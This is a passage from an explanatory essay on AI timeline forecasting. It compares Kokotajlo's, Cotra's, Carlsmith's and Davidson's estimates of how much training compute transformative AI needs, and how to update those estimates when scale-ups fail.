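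Kokotajlo answers his own question with 90%. He says his reasoning alone would give 99%, but he lowers it to allow for unknown problems and other people's disagreement. He compares the 90% with the roughly 50% implied by Cotra's median, which he read off her graph with a ruler.

Five promising projects support a figure like 99% only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. If each had a 60% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 99% if they were independent, but 60% if they all succeeded or failed together. The projects share important assumptions. OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both rely on neural networks continuing to improve with scale. Kokotajlo later put about 20% on that improvement levelling off within the next 6 OOMs, which he thought would probably make Amp(GPT-7) fail.

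In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why nobody had made Neuromorph work for a worm. Running a hundred generations of a hundred 302-neuron worm brains, each for a day, would take only about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost about $3. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to imitate per neuron, because their genes can specify every cell individually, while the human genome is far too small to do that for a human brain. Shah replied that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost only to $300. Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the least promising of the five, though he still gave it more than an even chance.

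Shah's broader reason for doubt was that human designs don't yet tend to be much better than evolution's. He argued that the brain is a resource-intensive design and that reproducing it with today's technology could take more than 12 OOMs. Another reader asked how a superb game player would transform the economy. Kokotajlo expected OmegaStar to plan and to understand its situation. He thought that once people had widely deployed it and its variants, it could automate a significant fraction of the economy and speed up AI research considerably, but he agreed that he hadn't yet written out the argument. Elsewhere, a critic argued that taking over the world involves billions of steps, compared with thousands in a game of StarCraft, and that learning to plan over so many steps could add several OOMs to the requirement. These are reasons to go below 90%, but somebody can accept all of them and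 still hold a credence well above 50%.

### What ten points more or less would do

To show how much the answer matters, Kokotajlo calculates what would happen if a forecaster accepted everything else in Cotra's model but put 80% on the requirement being at most 10³⁵ FLOP. He keeps the shape of her distribution below that point and multiplies all the credence there by 80/50, or 1.6. Her forecast reached 30% shortly after 2040 and 50% shortly after 2050. The multiplication raises that 30% to 48%, which is almost the median, so the median comes about ten years earlier.

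This method makes the density drop abruptly at 10³⁵ FLOP, from 1.6 times its original value to 0.4 times, a factor of four, even though that point has no special significance. Kokotajlo calls this silly. He thinks the density should already be fairly low by 10³⁵, which would put more of the 80% at smaller scale-ups and bring the median forward a little further.

### From twelve orders of magnitude to six

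Three people who reviewed the post together thought it depended on somebody obtaining 12 more OOMs of compute fairly soon, and they found no good argument that anyone could. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect this either. He was using +12 OOMs to reach a conclusion about +6, in roughly these steps:

1. With 2020 algorithms, +12 OOMs would very probably be enough.
2. A forecaster who accepts this should remove most of their credence from larger requirements and renormalise the rest, which means scaling it up so that the total is 100% again and the remaining possibilities keep their relative sizes.
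3. The resulting distribution should not drop steeply just past +12, so it should begin to fall several OOMs earlier.
4. The first 6 OOMs therefore get substantial credence.

He was also fairly confident that if +6 OOMs were enough with 2020's ideas, transformative AI would arrive by 2030. So step 4 gives a near-term forecast even though nobody comes close to 10³⁵ FLOP.

The reviewers questioned the second step with a comparison to money. One asked why showing how to make a product for a trillion dollars should change anyone's mind about whether it can be made for a million. If the plan also worked for a million, its author should have described the cheaper version.

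Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose you hear that workers are about to build a bridge near his home town. You know nothing about bridges and think it might take anywhere from 10² to 10⁹ tons of steel. You then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. The new bridge almost certainly won't need more than that, so you have to move the credence you had on larger amounts. He thinks you should spread it over all the smaller amounts rather than pile it up just below the limit.

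If your credence was flat per order of magnitude (OOM), each of the 7 OOMs started with 14%. The remaining range is about 3.7 OOMs wide, and each full OOM in it now gets 27%. Your credence that the bridge needs less than 1,000 tons has almost doubled, although you learned only about a far larger bridge.

The bridge is a good example of renormalising because the record gives no evidence about whether a local bridge is closer to 500 tons or 50,000. A trillion-dollar plan may be different because its details can show why the product is expensive, and the fact that somebody chose to present it suggests that they had nothing cheaper.

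Kokotajlo accepted that his choice of 12 OOMs should make readers a little suspicious, since they might think he would have written about 6 if 6 had been enough. But in the comments on his post, he said he deliberately aimed at +12 instead of +6 because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI. If so, his choice is weaker evidence than it seems about what he thought 6 OOMs could do.

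### How steep a distribution can be

Kokotajlo also argued from the shape of the distribution, without relying on renormalisation. He drew the distribution he would expect from somebody who accepts 80% for the first 12 OOMs but badly wants to avoid short timelines. The first OOM gets 1%, the second 2%, the third 3%, and so on. Even then, the first 6 OOMs get 21% in total, and the first 12 get 78%.

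He thought even this was unreasonably steep. If 2% goes to requirements beyond the evolution anchor, 20% remains for the 6 OOMs between +12 and +18, or about 3% each. Credence then falls from 12% in the twelfth OOM to 3% in the thirteenth. He asked why anyone should be so much more confident in 11 OOMs than in 13, given how little anyone knows about AI.

One reviewer's reason for such a drop was that if AI developers had 12 more OOMs and still failed, something must be fundamentally wrong with their methods, and one more OOM would be unlikely to fix it. That's plausible, but a failure at +10 would also suggest a fundamental problem, so this reasoning supports a gradual decline that begins before +12, much as Kokotajlo wanted.

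A smooth distribution can still put very little probability on the first 6 OOMs. The table compares Kokotajlo's drawing with a flat distribution and three bell curves, all with about 80% on the first 12 OOMs.

| Distribution over the requirement | First 6 OOMs | 7th to 12th | 11th alone | 13th alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat to +12, then lower to +18 | 40% | 40% | 7% | 3% |
| Rising by 1 point per OOM to +12, then lower to +18 | 21% | 57% | 11% | 3% |
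| Bell curve, standard deviation 4 | 24% | 55% | 9% | 6% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 | 12% | 68% | 12% | 8% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 2.4 | 5% | 75% | 16% | 10% |

All three bell curves fall more gently past +12 than Kokotajlo's drawing, yet the narrowest puts only 5% probability on the first 6 OOMs. So a rule against steep drops past the bound doesn't establish his conclusion by itself, and the forecaster also needs a rule against putting too much credence in the middle.

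Kokotajlo did state a rule that anybody with more than 60% between 7 and 12 OOMs is overconfident. Under that rule, someone with 80% on the first 12 OOMs can have at most 60% on the last 6 of them, and so must have at least 20% on the first 6. This is simple subtraction, so the whole argument depends on the 60% limit.

The 60% limit would rule out a bell curve centred near +9 with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, because about 68% of any bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre. Barnett used that standard deviation for his own estimate in 2023. Someone who trusts evidence such as the size of the brain could reasonably be that confident, though someone who doesn't could reasonably want a much wider distribution. The limit is a fair warning against overly precise forecasts, but forecasters still need to examine the evidence for the peak.

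### Two coins and a misleading update

Another of the three reviewers raised the most serious objection to the second step. He argued that renormalising is correct only if the new evidence bears equally on every possibility it doesn't rule out, and he illustrated this with a game.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. You score 1 if the first lands heads, 2 if only the second does, and 3 if neither does. Before looking, you should give these scores credences of 50%, 25% and 25%. You then see that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. The tosses are independent, so the first coin still has an even chance of being heads, and scores of 1 and 2 should now get 50% each. All the credence from 3 goes to 2, whereas renormalising would wrongly divide it between 1 and 2, giving 67% and 33%.

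The general rule is Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis T and evidence e,

new credence in T = old credence in T × P(e | T)/P(e),

where P(e | T) is how probable the evidence was if T is true, and P(e) is how probable it was overall. The second coin had a 50% chance of landing heads overall. If the score is 1, the chance was also 50%, so the credence in 1 stays at 50%. If the score is 2, the second coin was certain to be heads, so the credence in 2 doubles from 25% to 50%.

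Now suppose that you see neither coin, and a friend who has seen both truthfully answers the question "Is the score 3?" with "No". The friend was certain to say this whether the score was 1 or 2, so your credences should now be 67% for 1 and 33% for 2. In both versions you learn that the score isn't 3, but looking at the second coin also eliminates half the ways of scoring 1.

The reviewer gave a similar example about AI. A forecaster has 20% credence that some approach X is viable, and if it is, at most 5 OOMs are needed. Without X, there is only a 0.1% chance that 5 are enough. The forecaster also puts 30% on needing at least 13 OOMs. Then they learn that another approach, Y, has a 95% chance of being viable and would need at most 12 OOMs. Their credence in needing 13 or more should fall to 5% or less. If they renormalised the rest of the distribution, their credence in 5 OOMs or fewer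 would rise from 20% to about 27%. But they have learned nothing about X, so that credence should stay at about 20%.

### What the two sides agreed on

Kokotajlo replied that the coin game still involves deleting possibilities and renormalising if you start with the four ways the coins can land. Seeing heads on the second coin removes two of them, one of which would have scored 1. He suggested two unknowns that might play the same role in a compute forecast: whether new ideas will arrive soon and whether current methods will keep improving with scale.

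Suppose there is a 20% chance that new ideas reduce the requirement to 6 OOMs or fewer. If they don't, there is a 60% chance that current methods scale well enough to succeed with 7 to 12 OOMs, and otherwise more than 12 are needed. The three ranges then get 20%, 48% and 32%. A forecaster who becomes certain that current methods scale well enough should move the whole 32% to the middle range and leave the first range at 20%. Renormalising would wrongly raise the first range to 29%.

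Kokotajlo accepted the logic but disagreed that methods which scale must need at least 7 OOMs, since they might need only 1 or 2. If there is a one-in-four chance that they need 6 or fewer, the ranges start at 32%, 36% and 32%. Learning that current methods scale then raises the probability for the first 6 OOMs from 32% to 40%. Renormalising would have raised it to 47%, so the correct increase is about half as large.

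The reviewer expected a small increase because his credence in very small scale-ups came mostly from surprises, such as several techniques combining unexpectedly well. He guessed that surprises accounted for 80% of his credence in fewer than 4 OOMs, and straightforward scaling for only 20%. If he began with 10% on that range and evidence multiplied only the straightforward part by 1.6, the total would rise to 11.2%, compared with 16% if the evidence multiplied all of it by 1.6.

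Kokotajlo argued for raising credence in nearer scale-ups by more than renormalising would. If 12 OOMs look like plenty, he reasoned, then 11 or even 10 look almost as good. The case against needing 13 or more therefore also counts somewhat against needing 11 or 12, but hardly at all against needing 3. In terms of Bayes' theorem, a forecaster who considers what could be done with +12 OOMs is more likely to be impressed if the true requirement is +3 than if it is +11, because in the latter case 12 would only just be enough.

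By the end, both agreed that the effect depends on how probable the evidence is under each possible requirement, and that this probability varies across the range, but they disagreed about how. The reviewer expected credence in 1 to 6 OOMs to increase, but less than proportionally. Kokotajlo conceded that forecasters are not completely ignorant about how his argument bears on small scale-ups, but he still thought it shifted credence disproportionately towards small scale-ups.

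The reviewer seems right about renormalisation as a general rule, since the coin game is a complete counterexample. It is less clear whether the compute case resembles the coin game. The resemblance is close for somebody who expects a small requirement only if there is a conceptual breakthrough, but weak for somebody who expects today's methods to succeed at +4 or +10 for much the same reasons.

### Carlsmith's 65%

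The philosopher Joe Carlsmith went through Kokotajlo's exercise project by project while the two discussed Carlsmith's report on the risk of AI seeking power. His forecast is for AI that outperforms people at important tasks, makes plans, and understands its strategic situation, which is a different threshold from transformative AI.

He first gave a 35% chance of success to scaling up language models that also handle images and sound, and then fine-tuning them. If that failed, he gave OmegaStar's longer and more varied training a 40% chance, which adds 26 percentage points (40% of the remaining 65%). He gave one-tenth of the remaining 39% to everything else, which adds about 4 points and brings the total to 65% by 10³⁵ FLOP.

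Considering the failures in order avoids treating five related projects as five independent chances. Carlsmith gave Neuromorph almost no extra probability because he thought it would work only if ordinary neural networks did. He also doubted that Skunkworks would produce the kind of AI he was forecasting.

Carlsmith gave 25% to 10²⁹ FLOP or less. Spreading his 65% evenly over 12 OOMs would have put 32.5% on the first 6, and he at first thought Kokotajlo was demanding this. His own numbers rise gently, from about 4.2% for each of the first 6 OOMs to about 6.7% for each of the next 6, which puts his median near +10 OOMs.

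Kokotajlo's 60% limit barely constrains a forecaster with these numbers. Someone with 65% on the first 12 OOMs could put 60% on the last 6 of them and only 5% on the first 6 without exceeding the limit. After they compared numbers, Kokotajlo agreed that someone whose total was well below 80% could give the first 6 OOMs relatively little probability.

Carlsmith subtracted 5 percentage points to get a forecast for 2030. He thought developers would need time to learn how to run such large projects, to collect the data and to persuade institutions to pay. He also wasn't sure that anyone would spend $50 billion on one training run by then. This left about 20%, somewhat higher than his usual estimate. He stressed that he was inventing the numbers as he went and that they would probably change.

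Carlsmith also worried that the exercise is persuasive partly because a trillion sounds impressive, and proposed trying the same exercise on earlier eras. Kokotajlo said that a trillion was just a number to him and that he had described the projects to make it more concrete. He was confident because neural networks had improved steadily with scale, and because language models had gained abilities as they grew, such as learning a new task from a few examples.

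His own forecast for 2030 was about 50%, and he thought the difference between 20% and 50% hardly mattered for decisions. Carlsmith thought it could matter, especially if AI is more dangerous when it arrives early.

### When a distant bound should move nearer credence

The reconstruction of Cotra's distribution puts about 10% on the first 6 OOMs, 40% on the next 6, and 50% on more than 12 OOMs being needed or no amount being enough. Suppose evidence like Kokotajlo's raises the total for the first 12 OOMs to 80%. The new credence in the first 6 depends on how probable that evidence was under each of these three possibilities. The probabilities below are invented, and every row brings the total for the first 12 OOMs to 80%.

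| Evidence if 1–6 OOMs are needed | Evidence if 7–12 are needed | Evidence if more are needed | New credence in the first 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| 60% | 75% | 18% | 13% |
| 40% | 70% | 16% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 16% | 20% |

A proportional increase, from 10% to 16%, is right when the evidence is equally likely whether the requirement is small or moderate. The bridge is one example, and the friend who says only that the score isn't 3 is another. The same increase is right if a reliable authority announces that 12 OOMs are enough and would have said so whether the requirement was +3 or +11.

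The increase should be smaller when the evidence concerns a particular method and the forecaster's near-term credence depends partly on something else. In the extreme case, small scale-ups would suffice only through a breakthrough unrelated to that method, and the bound should leave near-term credence unchanged. The evidence then has to be less probable if 1 to 6 OOMs are needed than if 7 to 12 are. This is possible even though 12 OOMs are certainly enough if 6 are, because the evidence is an argument that the particular method would work, and that method may be hopeless even if a breakthrough makes 6 OOMs enough.

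Raising credence in nearer scale-ups more than proportionally requires evidence that 12 OOMs are far more than enough. Kokotajlo thought he had provided this evidence, while his reviewers thought he had shown only that 12 OOMs would probably be enough.

For someone who starts with Cotra's distribution, these cases differ by at most 10 percentage points. None comes near Kokotajlo's own view. He thought the first 6 OOMs deserve about as much credence as the next 6, which puts around 45% on the first 6 given his total of 90%. A forecaster who started with a flat distribution over the first 12 OOMs, with 25% on each half, would reach 40% on each half by renormalising to a total of 80%. So the shape of the starting distribution matters more here than the dispute over how to update it.

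A forecaster can also ask directly whether 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough. Kokotajlo recommends this for groups who already agree that 10³⁵ would be, and suggests asking about 10⁴¹ for groups who doubt it. Some of his five projects are less plausible at 10²⁹ FLOP than others. OmegaStar could use 10³⁰ FLOP just to match AlphaStar at StarCraft, so a brain-sized version might exceed the budget. Neuromorph would have ten thousand simulated brain-years instead of ten billion. The language model remains the most plausible, because he expected one trained with about 10²⁹ FLOP to predict text better than people do. The case for 10²⁹ therefore depends much more on language models than the case for 10³⁵, which drew on all five projects.

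## What to conclude when a scale-up has not been enough

Better algorithms and larger training runs have probably taken developers past the equivalent of 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the lower of the two levels that Kokotajlo and Carlsmith discussed. A forecaster who thinks this was not enough for transformative AI has to decide whether to raise or lower the probability that the next few orders of magnitude will be enough. Either can be reasonable, depending on the shape of the distribution over required compute and how much of its probability lies far beyond today's level.

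### Hazard per order of magnitude

The hazard per OOM is the probability that the next factor of ten suffices, given that all earlier ones did not. If k OOMs have failed, it is

h(k) = (F(k + 1) − F(k))/(1 − F(k)).

The numerator is the credence the forecaster originally gave to the next OOM, and the denominator is the total credence they originally gave to requirements above k. For the next m OOMs together, F(k + m) replaces F(k + 1).

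Renormalising in this way was wrong in the coin game, but it is correct here. If the true requirement is above k, however far above, a scale-up of k OOMs was certain to fail. The failure alone therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of requirements above k.

The table uses the earlier example, in which the requirement lies between 0 and 20 OOMs above today's level. It adds a distribution with a constant hazard and no upper limit, set so that the first 4 OOMs get 20% of the probability.

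| Requirement distribution | First 4 OOMs | Next 4, after 4 failed | Next 4, after 8 failed | Next 4, after 12 failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat per OOM | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Log-uniform in the number of OOMs, cut-off 1 | 46% | 43% | 44% | 56% |
| Log-uniform in the number of OOMs, cut-off 0.1 | 70% | 43% | 44% | 56% |
| Bell curve, centre +10, standard deviation 3 | 2% | 24% | 66% | 91% |
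| Constant hazard | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Under the flat distribution, 4 failed OOMs rule out a range that held 20% of the credence. The other 80% is spread evenly over 16 OOMs, so the next 4 have a 25% chance of being enough. After k failed OOMs, the hazard (the chance that the next OOM is enough) is 1/(20 − k), which rises from 5% for the first OOM to 100% for the last. Similarly, if a key is certainly in one of 20 drawers, each empty drawer makes the next one more likely to hold it. After the 4 failed OOMs, the forecaster's median requirement rises from +10 to +12 OOMs, but the distance still to go falls from 10 OOMs to 8.

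If +4 OOMs has not been enough, the distribution that is log-uniform in the number of OOMs gives a 43% chance that +8 will be. This is because the step from +4 to +8 is one doubling, out of the 2.3 doublings between +4 and the upper end at +20. The arbitrary lower cut-off no longer matters, because all the credence it affected was in the range that failed. The hazard, which is the chance of success per additional OOM given failure so far, falls until about +7.4 OOMs and then rises as the upper end gets close.

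Under the bell curve, the probability given to the next 4 OOMs rises from 2% to 24% for a different reason. The new range, from +4 to +8, is closer to the peak. The forecaster has learned almost nothing from the failure, which removes only 2% of the credence, and would have given this range 23% in advance.

With a constant hazard, each OOM has a 5.4% chance of being enough if all the earlier ones failed, and the distribution beyond any point that has failed has the same shape as the original. About a third of the original distribution's credence lies beyond +20 OOMs.

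Whether two distributions agree before the scale-up is therefore a poor guide to whether they agree after it fails. The flat distribution and the constant hazard both start at 20%, but after 12 failures the flat distribution gives 50% and the constant hazard still gives 20%. The flat distribution and the bell curve differ widely at first, nearly agree after 4 failures, and differ again after 8. The scale-up's failure is only weak evidence about which of those two is better, since the flat distribution gave it an 80% chance and the bell curve 98%.

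Reserving credence for the possibility that no amount in the range is enough slows the rise. Each failure still makes each remaining OOM more likely to be enough, but it also makes it more likely that none will be. With 15% reserved, the flat distribution gives the first 4 OOMs 17%. If they fail, the next 4 get about 20% and the reserve grows to 18%. After 16 OOMs have failed, the last 4 get only 53% and the reserve is 47%.

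A failed scale-up can lower credence in an optimistic theory and still raise the chance that the next one will be enough. In the earlier mixture of five theories, with peaks from +2 to +18 OOMs, credence in the theory with the lowest peak falls from 20% to about 8% if the first 4 OOMs are not enough. But the chance that the next 4 OOMs will be enough is then 26%, compared with 18% for the first 4, because they include the second theory's peak.

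### Laplace's rule of succession

The hazard can also fall with every failure, as it does in Tom Davidson's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how AI works and how close AGI seemed. He asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that the effort hadn't yet produced AGI.

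He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for a puzzle about sunrises. A person knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days, and wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day and spread his credence evenly over all values of that chance from 0 to 1. The answer is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

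For AGI, each year of research is a trial that might succeed, and after n failures the chance of success in the next one is 1/(n + 2). If the field began with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, there were 64 failures by 2020, so the chance for the following year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%. This leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

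Davidson rejects this calculation because the same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. This initial optimism also affects the 2020 forecast, because only the recorded failures lower its probability of success.

The rule's result also depends on how long a trial is assumed to last, and nothing about research makes a month, a year or two years the natural choice. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% with one trial per year, 83% with one every two years, and 99% with one per month.

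### Semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials with an unknown chance of success, but replaced Laplace's even spread with a family of distributions that have two adjustable numbers. The first is the first-trial probability q, the chance that the first trial succeeds. The second is the number of virtual successes v, which controls how fast failures lower the estimate. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

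1/(1/q + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where q, the chance of success on the first trial, is 1/2 and v, the number of virtual successes, is 1. If q is 1/100 and v is 1, a hundred failures lower the chance of success on the next trial to 1/200. With the same q, they lower it to 1/110 if v is 10 and to 1/1100 if v is 0.1. Davidson found the drop to 1/110 too small and the drop to 1/1100 too large, and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

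The hazard falls because each failure is evidence that every trial has a low chance of success. A similar effect occurs with a button that a coin toss has set to have either an 80% or a 1% chance of making a sound on each press. The first press has a 40.5% chance of making a sound. If it's silent, the 1% setting becomes more likely, and the chance for the second press drops to about 14%, even though the button hasn't changed.

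The first-trial probability has the largest effect on the forecast. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields have tried to build, and with inventions that transformed work and society. For a trial of one year, his central value is 1/300 and his range is 1/1000 to 1/100. With a 1956 start and one virtual success, the central value gives a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036, and the range gives 1.5% to 8.9%. The 64 years of failure reduce an annual chance of 1/1000 only to 1/1064. Someone who puts the probability by 2036 well below 5% must therefore have expected from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or be relying on evidence that the framework leaves out.

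In *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI says that the conclusions depend very heavily on the choice of comparisons. Its summary gives 4% as the central first-trial probability, but this seems to be a mistake, because 4% is the forecast for 2036 that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300.

The start date determines how many failures count. Davidson sometimes moved it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy enough hardware to match Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, this raises the forecast from 8.9% to 12%, because 44 years of failure no longer count.

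### When a trial is an increase in compute

A year with a large scale-up presumably offers a better chance of success than a year without one, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. About 231 such increases multiply compute by ten (ln 10/ln 1.01 ≈ 231.4). He used percentage increases because he was uncertain about the order of magnitude of the compute required. Fixed increases would have put nearly all the credence into one or two orders of magnitude.

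With one virtual success, the formula becomes simple enough to compare with the flat distribution. The chances of failure on successive trials multiply, and nearly everything cancels. If M is the median number of OOMs from the start and k OOMs have failed, the chance that the next m are enough is very nearly

m/(M + k + m).

If M is 16, the first 4 OOMs get a 20% probability, the same as under the flat distribution over 20 OOMs. After k OOMs have failed, the next 4 get 4/(20 + k), compared with 4/(20 − k) under the flat distribution. The probability therefore falls to 17% after 4 failed OOMs and 12.5% after 12, while under the flat distribution it rises to 25% and then 50%.

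Davidson tried several ways of setting the inputs for compute. In one, he started from the compute a dollar could buy in 1956 and put the median at 10²⁴ FLOP, a human brain's computation over 30 years at the rate Carlsmith estimated. In another, he started at 10²¹ FLOP and put the median at the evolution estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP. He chose 10²¹ FLOP because it is the brain's computation over about two weeks, and he assumed developers would have to run an AGI at least that long to find its faults.

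The second version assumes a harder problem than the first but gives a higher forecast for 2036, about 17% rather than 12%. GPT-3 was 17.7 OOMs above the first version's starting point but only 2.5 above the second's. The hazard just after GPT-3 was therefore about 1/(18.2 + 17.7), or 2.8% per OOM, in the first version and 1/(20 + 2.5), or 4.4% per OOM, in the second.

He also tried a distribution that was flat per OOM from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, with 20% set aside for larger requirements. It gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest run then cost $100 million and 29% if it cost $100 billion. The version with its median at 10⁴¹ gave 13% and 22%. If runs up to k OOMs above 10²¹ FLOP have failed, the hazards per OOM are 1/(25 − k) for the flat distribution and 1/(20 + k) for the other. These are equal at k = 2.5, which is almost exactly where GPT-3 was, so in 2020 the two models gave about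 the same chance that the next small increase in compute would be enough. The gap between 29% and 22% arises because further failures raise the hazard in the flat model and lower it in the other.

His overall forecast combines three definitions of a trial, based on years, compute, and 1% increases in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for low, central and high first-trial probabilities.

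| A trial is | Low | Central | High | High, with a later start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the largest amount of compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

In the central case, he gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for AGI being impossible. He then lowered each model's weight in proportion to the probability it gave to AGI by 2020. The result was about 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

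### Should failure raise the hazard or lower it?

Davidson recommends the flat distribution over his own framework for anyone who is confident that AGI will arrive by some end point, such as the compute of evolution. He thinks a flat distribution is arbitrary without a good end point.

His falling hazard has the opposite weakness, because it must assign a high probability to enormous compute requirements. The version with its median at 10⁴¹ FLOP gives a 50% chance that the requirement exceeds evolution's compute and a one-third chance that it exceeds 10⁶¹ FLOP. Cotra did not see how anyone could defend the 50% figure. Davidson chose it to be conservative, and says the framework handles end points badly.

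The tails of a bell curve shrink so fast that, past the peak, each failure makes the forecaster more confident that the next attempt will succeed. Davidson considers this unreasonable for a distribution over years, since nobody should become steadily more hopeful after 500 years of failed research. He thinks a bell curve over OOMs could be reasonable if an end point justifies it. In the 20-OOM example, after failure through +12, the curve gives a 91% chance of success within the next 4 OOMs. But someone whose theory predicted success near +10 should probably have begun to doubt the theory by then.

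The hazard can also rise first and fall later. Davidson considered models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so success is very unlikely early on, before there has been time for all of them. With the chance of success in the first century held at about 25%, the annual hazard in these models rose above that of the simple model after 25 to 50 years and later declined.

A rising hazard seems right for a forecaster who trusts the upper limit on the compute needed, and a falling hazard for one who doubts that more compute is what AI needs. A forecaster who is unsure can give weight to both, as long as they adjust the weights after each failed scale-up.

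All these calculations treat a training run as either a success or a failure. Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the AI systems of 2020 were far from AGI. Once systems come close to the threshold, ignoring what they can do makes the probabilities too low. The capabilities of a failed system may be better evidence than the failure itself about whether the next order of magnitude of compute will be enough.

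### A flat distribution drawn up in 1956

Carlsmith wanted to know how much credence reasoning from large scale-ups would have put on each million-fold increase in compute in earlier eras. Davidson's figures allow a rough test of the flat distribution. He assumes that a dollar bought 11 OOMs more compute in 2020 than in 1956, and that GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost $4.6 million. A dollar in 1956 therefore bought about 650,000 operations. The evolution estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is 35.2 OOMs above that, so a flat distribution gives each OOM 2.8% and the first million-fold scale-up 17%.

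GPT-3's training compute was 17.7 OOMs above the starting point, and Grok 4's, by Epoch AI's estimate, was 20.9 OOMs above it. The distribution would have given a 50% chance that GPT-3's compute was enough and a 59% chance that Grok 4's was. The table assumes that Grok 4's compute was not enough and compares this distribution with two others that have the same starting point.

| Distribution drawn up in 1956 | Chance that Grok 4's compute would be enough | Chance for the next 4 OOMs, given failure |
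|---|---|---|
| Flat per OOM up to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 59% | 28% |
| Log-uniform in the number of OOMs, cut-off 1, up to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 85% | 34% |
| Falling hazard, median at 10²⁴ FLOP | 53% | 9% |

The flat distribution does fairly well by this standard. It gave the actual outcome a 41% chance, nearly three times the 15% from the distribution that favours small scale-ups. But the falling hazard gave it 47%, so nearly seventy years of history hardly help in choosing between the two, even though the flat distribution now gives the next 4 OOMs a 28% chance of being enough and the falling hazard gives them 9%. The 21 failed OOMs also aren't independent tests, because they all concern one unknown requirement and show only that it lies above a certain point.

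The test also relies on choices that nobody made in 1956. The estimate of evolution's compute came much later, and raising the upper end from 10⁴¹ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP would lower the 59% to 39%. The lower end is implausibly low. A person with a desk calculator, taking ten seconds per operation, could do 650,000 operations in 75 days, and people knew without an experiment that this wouldn't produce a thinking machine. Starting from a million dollars of compute lowers the 59% to 51%, and starting from 10²¹ FLOP lowers it to 28%.

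Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect. If the improvements since 1956 were worth 5 OOMs of compute, training runs have effectively covered 26 of the 35 OOMs, and the flat distribution would have assigned a 74% probability to that range.

Kokotajlo replied to Carlsmith that his own reasoning would not have produced short forecasts in the past. He relies on trends showing that neural networks improve with scale, and nobody had such trends to extrapolate before about 2010. Experts then would probably have doubted that a gigantic language model could even write grammatical English. Compute was also growing so slowly that people would have expected it to increase by one or two orders of magnitude in a decade, while he expected five or six for the 2020s. The largest networks have also only recently begun to approach the size of the human brain.

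These are good reasons to think that the 1956 test is little evidence for or against his argument. But they defend a distribution with extra credence in the present decade, which requires evidence about neural networks and brains. A forecaster who chose a flat distribution for lack of such evidence can't use the same defense.

### How much of the 2020 range is already behind us

The forecasts of 2020 and 2021 can be checked more directly because they include their starting points. Training runs grew much faster than in the slower of Davidson's two scenarios, where cheaper hardware and higher spending would together add about 3.3 OOMs between GPT-3 and 2036. Grok 4 used 3.2 OOMs more training compute than GPT-3 in mid-2025, so nearly all of that scale-up happened eleven years early. Davidson's four ways of setting up the compute calculation had given the scale-up a 7% to 15% chance of producing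 AGI, so anyone who accepted those estimates should hardly be surprised that it didn't.

Algorithmic gains of threefold to sixfold a year added another 2.4 to 3.9 OOMs over the same five years. Effective compute therefore grew by 5.6 to 7.1 OOMs after GPT-3. Grok 4 was equivalent to a run of between 10^29.1 and 10^30.6 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 6.1 to 7.6 OOMs above the start of Kokotajlo and Carlsmith's scale at 10²³ FLOP.

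The table shows how three forecasts change, assuming for now that 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms has not been enough. It uses the reconstruction of Cotra's distribution and splits Kokotajlo's 90% into roughly even halves. Carlsmith's figures are for his own threshold.

| Forecast | At most 10²⁹ FLOP | At most 10³⁵ FLOP | At most 10³⁵ FLOP, after 10²⁹ fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10% | 50% | 44% |
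| Carlsmith | 25% | 65% | 53% |
| Kokotajlo | 45% | 90% | 82% |

All three become less confident that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough, but they also give the next 6 OOMs a much better chance of being enough than they gave the first 6. Carlsmith gives the next 6 a 53% chance, compared with 25% for the first 6. His median requirement rises from nearly +10 OOMs to +11.6, but after the first 6 OOMs of scale-up, that is only 5.6 OOMs away.

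The failure favours Cotra's forecast over the other two, though not by much. Cotra's forecast gave it a 90% chance, and the others gave it 75% and 55%. Someone who gave all three forecasts equal weight beforehand should now give them weights of 41%, 34% and 25%. Their overall credence that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough should then fall from 68% to 57%.

The update also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The next table spreads Carlsmith's credence evenly within each of his two 6-OOM ranges and includes a rate that counts only gains that are the same at every scale.

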